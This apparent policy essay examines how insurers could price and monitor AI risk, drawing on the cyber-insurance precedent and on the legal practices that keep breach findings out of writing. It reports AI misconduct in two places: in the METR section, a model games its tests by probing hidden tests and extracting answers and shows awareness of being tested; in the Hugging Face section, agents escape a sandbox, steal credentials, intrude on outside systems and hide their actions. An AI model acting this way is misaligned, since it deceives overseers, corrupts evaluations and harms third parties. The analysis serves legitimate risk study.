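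The strongest method is continuous access to the developer's logs, which record what each agent did, which alerts went off and how staff responded. It is the only method that covers real use on every day of the policy. But the developer would have to give an outsider its trade secrets and possible evidence for future lawsuits, and the insurer would need staff who could interpret the logs.

Monitoring customers closely has worked in other kinds of insurance. Trout cites a study of American drivers by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, in which safer drivers tended to accept monitoring in exchange for a possible discount, and then became 30 percent safer. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear power industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it rates poorly. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety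 index that the industry usually keeps private. An insurer with good access can tell safer companies from riskier ones even when serious accidents are rare. But the nuclear inspectors could draw on decades of engineering knowledge about how reactors fail, and AI insurers have nothing comparable.

### The precedent of cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect AI insurers to rely on crude information because cyber insurers did. Schwarcz, a law professor, wrote the 2022 critique of regulation by insurance with Kenneth Abraham, and Wolff studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University. They made the argument in a research paper in August 2025 and in two shorter essays that autumn.

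In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The government and the industry both expected insurers to learn from claims which security controls worked, and to offer discounts to companies that adopted them. They also expected insurers to keep up with new threats better than regulators, because policies renew every year. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to make computer systems more secure.

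They trace the failure partly to missing data. California passed the first American data breach notification law in 2002, but companies generally had no duty to report ransomware, espionage or attacks that knocked their systems offline. Most kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits, so insurers could not tell how often these attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims predicted new ones poorly, as a surge in ransomware losses showed.

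Insurers had just as much trouble assessing individual companies. They sent long questionnaires asking whether a company encrypted its data or used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes to both even if it had set up the encryption badly or left some old accounts protected by a password alone. A technical inspection would have caught these mistakes, but inspections are expensive, and *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that brokers and clients pressed for light checks. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor.

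Most insurers could not measure security, so they set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry. Companies that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance. Insurers also had little evidence about which safeguards were worth rewarding, because their claims files did not always record which ones were in place when an attack succeeded.

Schwarcz and Wolff think most of these problems will be worse for AI. Companies rarely have to report AI incidents, so the public record consists mainly of failures that were impossible to hide. The victim of a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used AI to write the malicious code. AI agents can also fail in very different ways, such as ordering unwanted supplies or sending money to the wrong account. Few insurers employ people who could audit these agents.

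Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that the argument has limits. Self-driving cars crash in public, and often enough for insurers to model the risk reliably. Guarantees of a narrow AI system's performance, such as Munich Re's, can also work. Schwarcz and Wolff are pessimistic about risks that are hidden, varied or rare, which include most catastrophic risks.

They propose regulating before harm occurs by making companies report incidents and carry out audits and tests. They concede that regulators would also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. But a regulator can collect reports from a whole industry, whereas an insurer can ask only its own customers and applicants.

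### How much of the difference a price must capture

A premium does not have to reflect a developer's risk perfectly to make safety worthwhile. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million a year and cuts a developer's expected insured losses from $8 million to $5 million. An insurer that could see the full effect would reduce the premium by $3 million. An insurer that saw the effect less clearly would pass on only a fraction, *r*, of that $3 million.

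The developer saves *r* × $3 million on its premium, so the measure pays for itself through the premium only if *r* is greater than one third. This calculation leaves out the loading. If the loading stays at 35 percent of the expected loss, the rate in the refund example, a fully informed insurer would cut the premium by $4.05 million and the threshold would drop to about one quarter.

The value of *r* depends on how good the insurer's check is. Suppose the insurer checks 100 developers, half of which have the measure. All 50 with the measure pass, but so do 25 of those without it, perhaps because the insurer asks whether the measure exists and not whether it works. The insurer can't tell the two groups apart, so it charges each of the 75 that pass their average expected loss of $6 million. The 25 that fail pay $8 million each.

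A developer without the measure has an even chance of passing, so it pays $7 million on average. A developer with the measure pays $6 million. The $1 million saving only just covers the cost of the measure.

| Developers without the measure that pass anyway | *r* | Average premium saving from the measure | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $3 million | Yes |
| 20% | 0.67 | $2 million | Yes |
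| 50% | 0.33 | $1 million | Breaks even |
| 80% | 0.11 | $333,000 | No |
| All | 0 | $0 | No |

When the price depends on revenue alone, the check makes no difference and *r* is zero. If the 100 developers have equal revenue, each pays $6.5 million. When one more developer adopts the measure, the insurer's expected losses fall by $3 million. Even if the insurer passes on the whole reduction at the next renewal, it will spread it over all 100 customers, so the developer that spent $1 million on the measure will get back $30,000.

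The developer may still adopt the measure to avoid uninsured losses or to keep its customers, but a premium based on its revenue gives it almost no additional reason to do so.

### Trout's reply

In January 2026, Trout published a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff. He agrees that AI risk is hard to price and that insurance will not improve safety without supporting public policy, but he disagrees that cyber insurance has failed.

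His main factual claim is that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, rather than relying only on annual questionnaires. Some of the information comes from large cloud companies, which already run their customers' systems. In the example, scanning would raise *r* by catching developers that pass the questionnaire without a working safeguard.

It is unclear how much this has changed prices. Trout gives no figures for how much premiums now vary with security, and his longer paper cites a 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, which found that new data and technology had a "largely symbolic" effect on insurers' behaviour. That study may be out of date, since Trout describes the improvement as recent. But in October 2025 Schwarcz and Wolff still reported that many insurers used questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients. The evidence that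 insurers set prices by revenue is also thin, because Schwarcz and Wolff's essays give no figures on how premiums respond to security.

Trout also points out that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing how to price it. If the insurer in the example refused to cover any developer without the $1 million measure, a developer that needed cover would adopt it even if *r* were zero. Cyber insurers now broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of attack. Riedenstein credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. The insurer must still verify that the safeguard works on every account, or it will have the same trouble it has with questionnaires.

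Insurers also need to know what to require. Trout suggests that they could insist on protections against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. Ordinary access controls, which limit who can use a system, are another possible requirement. To show how poorly companies secure AI, Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 13 percent of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. The 97 percent figure also suggests that insurers should make access controls a condition of cover, though it would be more persuasive with a comparison to companies that had no breach. Nobody has a safeguard against a model deceiving its developer that is as simple or as well understood as a second login step.

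### Care and activity

Trout's most original point is about premiums that ignore safeguards. The harm a company causes depends on its care, meaning how cautiously it acts, and its activity, meaning how much it does. A driver can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. A premium based on mileage doesn't reward careful driving, but it does make each extra trip more expensive.

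A premium based on revenue works in a similar way. Suppose each developer in the example has $2 billion in revenue, so its $6.5 million premium equals 0.325 percent of sales. A new product that brings in $200 million would add $650,000 to the premium. If the developer expected the product to earn only $400,000 in profit before the added premium, it would drop the launch. Trout argues that even crude premiums could slow a reckless race between AI companies by making them pay now for damage that might happen later.

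This argument is sound, but the effect may be small. If the new product would earn $40 million, a $650,000 premium is unlikely to stop it. If the product would cause $10 million of expected harm a year, the premium would equal only 6.5 percent of that. A crude price restrains activity properly only if it is high enough for the group as a whole.

Trout offers cyber insurance as evidence that insurers can get the overall level of premiums right. In 2017, WannaCry caused about $60 million of insured losses and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio was 32.4 percent. From 2015 to 2017, only about 5 percent of the specialist insurers he examined paid out more than they earned in premiums. These figures show that cyber insurance was profitable, but they are weaker evidence that the price matched the risk. Trout treats a loss ratio below 40 percent as a sign of possible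 overcharging, and he notes that exclusions and sub-limits protected insurers from the largest losses.

Revenue is also a poor measure of a developer's dangerous activity. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a test earns no revenue. Under revenue pricing, a developer that runs thousands of experimental agents internally would pay no more than one with the same revenue that runs ten. An insurer that wanted to restrain the riskiest activity would have to base premiums on a closer measure of that activity, such as the hours agents run with access to outside systems. The developer would then have to let the insurer verify those hours.

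### What a test score leaves out

An underwriter might use test results instead of a questionnaire, and the developer's own are the easiest to obtain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the three models in that family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, where the concern is help with weapons, but not in AI self-improvement. An underwriter learns from these ratings that the models could do serious harm if misused. But the ratings don't measure how often the safeguards fail in use, and the number of claims depends on that.

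Independent tests can also be hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three. METR estimates a model's "50 percent time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model with a longer horizon can do more without help.

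Sol cheated often, and METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
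|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given, and beyond the range the tests measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest of the three estimates at nearly seven working weeks, and the lowest is about a day and a half. METR did not consider any of them robust. Without a reliable result from its own independent test, it relied partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on benchmark scores shared by the developer, OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

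An insurer would also want to know about the cheating itself, because an agent that looks for a hidden answer key in a test might also look for a way around the approval step in a customer's payment system. Transformer reports that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An underwriter who compared only the standard scores would charge the same for both models, regardless of how each reached its score.

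A model may also behave differently when customers use it than it does in tests. METR thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and customers write their own instructions. Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. If a model can tell when someone is testing it, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

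METR had better access than an insurer would usually get. OpenAI let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and told it about incidents inside the company. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An insurer that relies on a test report should find out who had the right to block it.

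METR's conclusions about Sol should also worry anyone designing a discount. METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that testing before release cannot settle this, because the testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

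If an insurer lowers premiums for developers that report few incidents, the easiest way to qualify is to look for fewer. A discount for harmless-looking chains of thought could be worse, because it would give developers a reason to train models against their chains of thought. METR praised OpenAI for not training Sol this way, since such training would push the model to conceal its intentions. An insurer would do better to reward the quality of monitoring, and to treat a developer that finds and reports problems as a better risk than one that reports none.

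### When hiding evidence costs less than preventing harm

A liability insurer may not want to know the truth about a developer's risks, although the discussion so far assumes that it does. It can save money by preventing accidents, but also by making it harder for victims to win in court.

In an invented example, a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and victims win their claims 80 percent of the time. The insurer could pay for a safety measure that halves the chance of an accident. It could also pay lawyers to make sure nobody writes down what went wrong, which halves the victims' chance of winning.

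| | Cost to the insurer | Expected harm | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $1 million | $800,000 |
| Pay for the safety measure | $200,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Keep the causes out of writing | $50,000 | $1 million | $400,000 |

Both options halve the insurer's payout. Silence costs a quarter as much and prevents no harm at all.

The best evidence that something like this happens comes from two papers based on the same 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022. The interviewees were 20 technical specialists who respond to cyberattacks, 16 people from insurance, 28 lawyers and five others, including regulators. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) also studies the lists of approved investigators and law firms that 24 cyber insurers published. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) concentrates on the lawyers. Schwarcz and Wolff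 worked on both papers, so the evidence is not independent of their later argument about AI.

A company that suffers a cyberattack typically calls its insurer's hotline, and a law firm answers. The lawyer, rather than the company, often then hires the technical investigators. This helps the lawyer claim that their findings are covered by legal privilege, which keeps certain communications out of court. Schwarcz and colleagues questioned 23 lawyers about handling breaches. None always encouraged a final written report, and about half said they normally told the investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5 percent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Another recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days over whether he could write that a server was vulnerable.

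Insurers mostly accepted this. Woods and colleagues found that one of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5 percent of its claims. A minority of underwriters objected that they could not learn which security controls worked. They were right, since an insurer that never finds out why an attack succeeded cannot know which safeguards deserve a discount.

Advice from outside the interviews is similar. *Privilege Under Fire*, from the American law firm Baker Donelson, warns that a forensic report not protected by privilege can show people suing the company how to make their case. Guidance for lawyers on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, includes insurers among the outsiders whose access to a report could weaken a claim of privilege. This is a direct obstacle to the strongest kind of checking by an AI insurer, because the logs that would help it price the risk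 could also help a victim prove negligence.

The interviews show how the practice works and why, but not how common it is across the industry or whether it leads to more attacks. Some participants saw no harm in it, and most of the lawyers thought companies were just as likely to follow spoken advice. Woods and colleagues also credit insurers with arranging quick, affordable help for companies that had no plan of their own.

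Employment practices insurance, which covers employers against claims such as discrimination, is another example. A 2015 study by Talesh, cited in Trout's paper, found that insurers mainly coached employers on how to avoid being sued and did less to promote a healthy workplace. An AI insurer could similarly press a developer to adopt long disclaimers and a safety committee that meets for show, both of which might help in court without making the model safer.

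### What disclosure and strict liability can fix

Trout thinks only public policy can close this gap between liability and harm. He argues that disclosure laws have already helped in cyber insurance, because companies try harder to prevent incidents when they are less able to hide them. But lawyers were still discouraging written reports when the interviews took place, nearly two decades after California's breach law. Some had become more reluctant after a 2020 ruling that Capital One, a bank, had to hand over its report to the people suing it.

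Most breach laws make a company admit that an attack happened but not explain in detail why. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore propose keeping investigators' reports confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, so that companies could write down frank advice. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis of how the attack happened. This is more promising than a simple duty to notify, because insurers would learn the causes of accidents and victims could still sue.

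California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report on their risks and safeguards, and it protects whistleblowers. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome it as a source of data. But it limits penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, which gives a developer's insurer little at stake. The Institute for Law & AI's 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* argue that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others unless they are liable for those costs.

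The form of liability also matters. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) explains that under negligence law, victims must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the company pays for foreseeable harm however careful it was. The paper recommends strict liability for some AI harms.

In the example above, strict liability would remove most of the profit from silence. If victims no longer had to prove carelessness, they might win 80 percent of the time whatever the developer had written down, so the $50,000 spent on lawyers would save nothing. The safety measure would still save the insurer $400,000. According to Trout, an insurer may also resist a new safety improvement under negligence law because courts could come to expect it of every customer. Strict liability could remove that incentive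 too.

Under strict liability, victims would still have to prove that the AI system caused the harm, so a developer could gain by hiding logs that link the system to the harm. Strict liability therefore needs a duty to preserve and disclose those logs. It also does not help insurers see how risky their customers are. The no-fault workers' compensation laws did little for safety at small employers, whose flat premiums left *r* close to zero.

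### How a regulator can measure what the insurer sees

A regulator can test how well an insurer assesses developers by asking for two quotes for the same developer, one with a particular safeguard and one without, and for the amount by which the insurer expects the safeguard to reduce its losses. If the insurer expects a reduction of $3 million but the quotes differ by $300,000, *r* is only 0.1. Identical quotes are a warning sign unless the insurer makes the safeguard a condition of cover, in which case the regulator should ask how the insurer checks that the safeguard is in place.

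The regulator should also read a sample of claims files. Each file should record what failed, which safeguards were in place and whether they worked. If most files contain legal bills and a settlement figure but no technical cause, the insurer is paying for accidents without learning from them. The same is true if the insurer cannot name a developer whose premium it raised, or whose cover it refused, because of something it found in a test or a log.

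## Keeping the assessment current when AI systems change within the policy year

Business insurance usually runs for twelve months, so the price and conditions an insurer sets in January normally hold until December, even if the developer replaces its main model in between.

### Why insurers rely on past claims

A car insurer forecasts next year's claims largely from last year's. If one driver in twenty had an accident and the average accident cost $5,000, the insurer expects to pay about $250 per driver. It adjusts that figure for known trends, such as rising repair costs. Adding more drivers to the sample makes the estimate more precise, but doesn't correct for later changes in the roads, cars or drivers. Car insurers can mostly accept that limitation because those things change slowly.

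The risks of an AI agent can change from month to month. The company with the refund agent might replace the underlying model in March. In May, shoppers might discover a phrase that persuades the agent to approve almost any refund, and share it online. In August, a court ruling might double victims' chances of winning a lawsuit, which would double the insurer's expected payout even though the agent was behaving as before. The company chose only the first of these changes, and might not learn of the second until it had already paid the refunds.

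Even sensible pricing factors can go out of date quickly. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish AI that people supervise from AI that runs with little or no oversight. A company can move an agent from one group to the other by changing a setting.

### How fast a clean record loses its value

Insurers of a new technology often have no claims to count, but they can still use a record without losses to estimate an upper limit on the loss rate. Suppose an insurer has watched 100 AI systems for a year each, or 100 system-years, and seen no losses. If the true loss rate were *r* a year, the chance of seeing no losses would be about e^(−100*r*), where e is roughly 2.718. That chance drops to 5 percent when *r* is 3 percent, so the insurer can be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 3 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three,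 because the limit is 3 divided by the number of system-years.

The limit applies to the year in which the insurer collected the record. To use it for next year's price, the insurer has to assume that the underlying rate of loss will stay the same. If that rate instead doubles every four months, or three times a year, next year's average will be eight times last year's, and the same clean record allows a rate of up to about 24 percent. If each loss costs $10 million, the highest expected loss that fits the record rises from $300,000 to $2.4 million per system.

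| How the hazard changes | Next year's average rate, compared with last year's | Highest rate that fits the clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | Half | 1.5% |
| Stays the same | Equal | 3% |
| Doubles every year | 2 times | 6% |
| Doubles every six months | 4 times | 12% |
| Doubles every four months | 8 times | 24% |

In the last case, the price is wrong from the first day, because a hazard that averaged 3 percent over last year would already have reached about 7 percent when the new policy began. The insurer could use just the most recent four months of data, but those contain only 33 system-years, which puts the limit for that period at 9 percent.

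The hazard may rise or fall as an AI system becomes more capable. A more capable refund agent may make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick, and the company may add safeguards faster than it gives the agent new powers. But the company may also trust the agent with larger refunds, which would make each mistake more expensive. An insurer would therefore be guessing about harm if it raised premiums in line with a measure of AI capability, or if it assumed nothing had changed.

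Some evidence suggests that cyber risk can change substantially within a policy year. Reuters' *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* (November 2026) reports that clients of the broker Marsh recorded 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October. If growth was steady between those dates, incidents doubled about every four and a half months, but two fortnights can't establish a trend. The figures also count incidents rather than insured losses. A Marsh executive attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI without saying how many.

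### The ransomware surge of 2019–2021

Cyber insurers have already faced a rapid change in risk. Claims for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose sharply from 2019. NAIC, the association of American state insurance commissioners, gives average loss ratios for 2017 to 2021, including legal defence costs, in its *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022). The 2022 figures are Aon's, reported by Ayers (2023) in *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022*.

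| Year | Loss ratio | Premiums written |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | $1.9 billion |
| 2018 | 35.3% | $2.0 billion |
| 2019 | 44.6% | $2.3 billion |
| 2020 | 66.9% | $2.8 billion |
| 2021 | 66.4% | $4.8 billion |
| 2022 | 45% | $7.2 billion |

The average cost of a cyber insurance policy rose by only 0.38 percent in 2020, according to NAIC's *Cyber Supplement 2020 Report*. The average claim grew by more than half, from $48,709 to $74,354, in an Aon analysis described in *Number of US Cyber Insurers, Premiums, and Loss Ratio Grew in 2020*. Price increases of 15 to 50 percent began only in the last quarter of 2020, according to industry reports that NAIC cited and Ayers summarised.

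When insurers did react, they sharply raised prices and reduced coverage. Total premiums from stand-alone cyber policies rose 94.7 percent in 2021 while the number of policies rose 31.8 percent, so the average premium went up by nearly half. NAIC reports that insurers often cut limits to between $1 million and $3 million, even at renewal, and set sub-limits for ransomware. Underwriters also looked more closely at applicants' security controls and at the suppliers with access to the applicants' networks.

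Yet the loss ratio stayed at about 66 percent in 2021, partly because annual policies delay the effect of a price rise. An insurer can usually charge a customer more only when the policy renews, and then earns the new premium over the next twelve months. If a policy is sold on October 1, the insurer earns only a quarter of the premium by the end of that year. American insurers wrote $4.8 billion of cyber premiums in 2021 but earned only $3.6 billion, and much of what they earned came from policies sold at the old prices.

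The surge did not threaten most insurers' survival. AIG's claims and legal costs came to 130.6 percent of its cyber premiums in 2021, but the average insurer collected more in premiums than it paid in claims. A regulator who checked only whether insurers could pay claims would have found little wrong, even though companies had almost no warning from 2020 prices that their risk had grown.

### Adaptive attackers or an unforeseen pandemic?

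Schwarcz and Wolff see the ransomware surge as evidence that insurers had failed to model attackers who adapt to their victims' defences. They think the steep price rises that followed showed how little insurers knew about predicting or preventing ransomware.

Trout blames the pandemic. Employees started working from home faster than IT departments could secure their connections, and criminals exploited people's fear and their reliance on official advice, which was easy to fake. He points out that life insurers, who build pandemics into their models, came through fairly well, whereas cyber insurers had not considered that a virus could raise their claims. He concludes that insurers price uncertain risks competently once they recognise them, but fail badly on risks they have never considered.

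The timing partly supports both accounts. The loss ratio rose by nine points in 2019, before the pandemic, so the pandemic cannot explain how the surge began. But the 2019 ratio of 44.6 percent was still within the 40 to 60 percent that Trout treats as a normal target, and the much larger rise came in 2020. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projects a loss ratio of 129 percent at Lloyd's for policies that began in 2019. Many of those policies ran well into 2020, so that figure fits both accounts.

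Trout also argues that loss ratios returned to their earlier level once the pandemic had passed, but a loss ratio can fall without any fall in risk. An insurer that pays $67 in claims for every $100 of premium has a ratio of 67 percent. If it charges $150 for the same cover and pays the same claims, the ratio drops to 45 percent. Aon's figures show total premiums growing by 50 percent in 2022 and the ratio falling from 67 to 45 percent. Some of that growth must have come from new customers, who brought claims of their own, and companies' security may have improved too, but higher prices could account for much of the recovery.

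Both sides are probably partly right, since attackers were already turning to ransomware when the pandemic gave them easier targets. If the main problem was attackers adapting, insurers need fresh data throughout the year, but if it was an outside shock, they need to imagine unfamiliar scenarios before they set the price. In January 2026 Trout wrote that AI risk would involve less adaptation by opponents than cyber risk, at least where AI systems weren't scheming against their creators, an exception that looked more important six months later.

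### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. According to Mondaq, an agent found an unpatched way out, stole login credentials and reached the open internet without being told to, because that was the most efficient route to its goal. The agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, adds that the agents took over resources and tried to hide what they had done. Hugging Face said it had contained the breach.

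In January, an insurer could have sent OpenAI a questionnaire asking whether it tested agents in a sandbox, who was responsible for them and how quickly it patched its software. Mondaq proposes similar questions for insurers to ask after the incident, including whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what stops agents from reaching data beyond their task. A developer could give honest, satisfactory answers to all of these in January and still have an unpatched vulnerability in July.

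The insurer could not have asked about agents that did not yet exist, or known whether they could find the gap. It might have learned more by asking what the developer does before putting a more capable agent into an existing sandbox. If the answer was "nothing", the insurer would have known in January that the developer's controls could fall behind its models. If the developer said it ran its own attacks on the sandbox before each new test, the insurer could have made those attacks a condition of cover and asked for the results.

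Stewarts thinks the victim's cyber policy could well pay for an intrusion like this one, because such policies typically cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The operator's cover is less certain. Its own cyber policy would not automatically pay for an attack on someone else, and its professional liability policy would generally require a wrongful act, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent. So the victim's insurer may be the most likely to pay, but it has no contract with the developer and cannot require the developer to repair its sandbox.

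Insurers have responded mainly by working on their policy wording. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, published in late August 2026 after Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, found that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies. QBE said it treats AI as a "risk amplifier" and still covers losses from a conventional cyber incident when AI leads to one. Beazley said it was developing new cover. An executive at Verisk, which produces the ISO forms, said parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for failures of a shared model and for costly decisions by an agent working as designed.

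Stewarts reported in December that exclusions that would have affected Hugging Face's position were still not widespread in cyber insurance. Many insurers have taken no public position. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study by the research organisation RAND that found most of the market silent on AI losses, though RAND inferred the size of the silent group by elimination. In *Viewpoint* in November, Phillips (2026) criticised both silence and blanket exclusions, calling an absolute exclusion a sign that an insurer cannot adapt its underwriting.

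None of the changes Reuters describes would make an insurer assess a developer more than once a year, although clearer wording helps victims and policyholders and settles which insurer has a reason to care. An MSIG executive said insurers would need to review their policy language continually, which is a different task from reviewing the customer's systems.

### Ways to update an assessment during the year

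Some changes to the contract would let an insurer act before renewal, but each depends on someone noticing that the risk has changed.

| Remedy | Who has to notice the change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter policies | The insurer, at each renewal | More paperwork, and less certainty for the customer |
| Reassessment at each model release | The developer, which announces the release | Repeated technical tests |
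| Duty to notify the insurer of changes | The policyholder | Disputes over what the policyholder should have reported |
| Right to cancel or reprice | The insurer | Cover may disappear when victims need it |
| Frequently revised standards | Whoever writes the standard | Repeated audits, and certificates for old versions |

Shorter policies let an insurer correct its price sooner, but do not give it any new information. If it renews a policy in May using the answers a company gave in January, its staff repeat the work and learn nothing new. Shorter terms also weaken one reason to buy insurance, which is protection against turning out to be riskier than anyone thought. With a four-month policy, a company may have to pay a higher premium soon after the extra risk is discovered.

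The refund example shows when reassessing the system is worth paying for. The insurer charged $270,000 in January for a 2 percent chance of a $10 million claim. Suppose the company replaces the model at the end of March and the yearly chance rises to 4 percent. The right premium for the whole year is now $472,500, so the insurer has charged $202,500 too little. A technical reassessment costing $30,000 would have recovered far more than it cost. If the claim were $1 million, the shortfall would be about $20,000 and the reassessment would cost more than it recovered.

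The insurer also doesn't know in advance which changes are dangerous. If it can charge for what it finds, reassessing every new model on the larger policy pays for itself only if more than about one change in seven doubles the risk. Insurers could save money by running quick automated tests first and calling in specialists only when the results differ from January's. Trout similarly argues that insurers should plan from the start to use methods that can adapt as fast as the technology, such as red-teaming.

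A developer's public release is also too late to reassess some risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release that would have triggered a review. For developers, the trigger should be the first time a more capable system runs with tools or network access that could let it harm outsiders. When a business buys its AI, the supplier may update the model without telling it. CSIS notes that insurers cannot see which models their customers run. The business can report a change to its insurer only if its contract requires the supplier to report it first.

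The cheapest remedy is to require the developer to notify the insurer of changes, which leaves the monitoring to the party that knows the system best. But the insurer then learns of a change only after the developer notices it, and a developer cannot report an escape that its agents have hidden. If the developer fails to report a change, an additional premium or a fine would penalise only the developer, whereas cancelling the cover could also leave victims without compensation.

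A right to cancel gives the insurer the most power, especially where the law requires companies to carry insurance. But an insurer that can cancel at any time has less reason to assess the developer carefully at the start. It may also cancel at the first sign of danger, when an outside inspector would be most useful. A regulator could limit these problems by requiring notice, keeping cover in force for harm that has already happened, and allowing the insurer to demand repairs before it cancels.

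A fixed annual premium can hide a new danger, and it can also delay a safety improvement. Suppose the company with the refund agent considers adding its $60,000-a-year human check in July. If the premium stays fixed until January, the check costs $30,000 over the rest of the year and saves nothing on the premium, so the company has a reason to wait. If the insurer reprices at once, the company saves $67,500 over the same six months, which gives it a reason to add the check right away.

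Standards are easier to update because one revision applies to many companies, so certification standards such as AIUC's for AI agents could spread a new safeguard widely. But if the standard changes every three months and audits are annual, a company certified in January may be three versions behind by the end of the year. Each revision should specify which new requirements apply immediately and which can wait for the next audit.

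A sensible arrangement would combine these remedies according to the size of the risk. A small business could keep its annual policy, report major changes and pass an automated test when it changes models. A frontier developer could pay a premium based on how many hours its agents have access to outside systems, and undergo a technical review before it gives a much more capable agent the same access.

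Insurers can also model accidents instead of waiting for claims. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that nuclear insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. Later experience was closer to the insurers' estimate, even though they had very few accidents to count. But a reactor design may stay in use for decades, so an engineer's analysis of how it could fail can stay useful for years.

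### When harm takes years to appear

Even an insurer that reprices every month can react too late if harm appears slowly. How much this matters to the insurer depends on which date determines whether a policy pays.

An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, even if the victim claims many years later. A claims-made policy covers claims made during the policy period, even if the harm happened earlier, though usually not if it happened before a date set in the policy. NAIC found that many cyber insurers use both.

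Suppose a hospital starts using an AI system to read scans in 2026. The system misses a patient's tumour that year, and the patient discovers the mistake and sues in 2031. Under an occurrence policy, the 2026 insurer pays, though it set its premium before anyone knew the system missed this kind of tumour. Under a claims-made policy, the 2031 insurer pays, and its premium can reflect what has been learned since 2026.

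Claims-made cover therefore protects the insurer better from an outdated price. It does less for the patient, because by 2031 the insurer may have excluded claims about that system, or the supplier may have closed and stopped buying insurance. Some policies let a company buy extra time to report claims after its cover ends, but a bankrupt company is unlikely to do so. The prospect of a higher premium in 2031 might lead a far-sighted supplier to test its system better in 2026, but it probably won't influence one that needs to raise money next month.

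Asbestos shows how occurrence cover can stay mispriced for years when harm is slow to appear. The cancers it causes typically develop decades after a person inhales the fibres. A worker exposed in 1955 might fall ill in 1985, and the insurer could then have to pay under the policy it sold in 1955. It could raise the price of its next policy or refuse to sell one, but it had already sold thirty more annual policies while workers went on inhaling the dust. The insurer could have corrected the price at each renewal, but in most of those years it saw little reason to in its claims record.

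AI harms may surface after months or years rather than decades, but even a short delay makes a clean record less informative. Suppose only one loss in five comes to light within a year. The insurer's 100 system-years without a known loss then count as only 20, and the highest annual loss rate consistent with the record rises from 3 percent to 15 percent. If the hazard is also doubling every four months, the upper limit for next year is 120 percent, or more than one loss per system, so the clean record barely limits the insurer's estimate.

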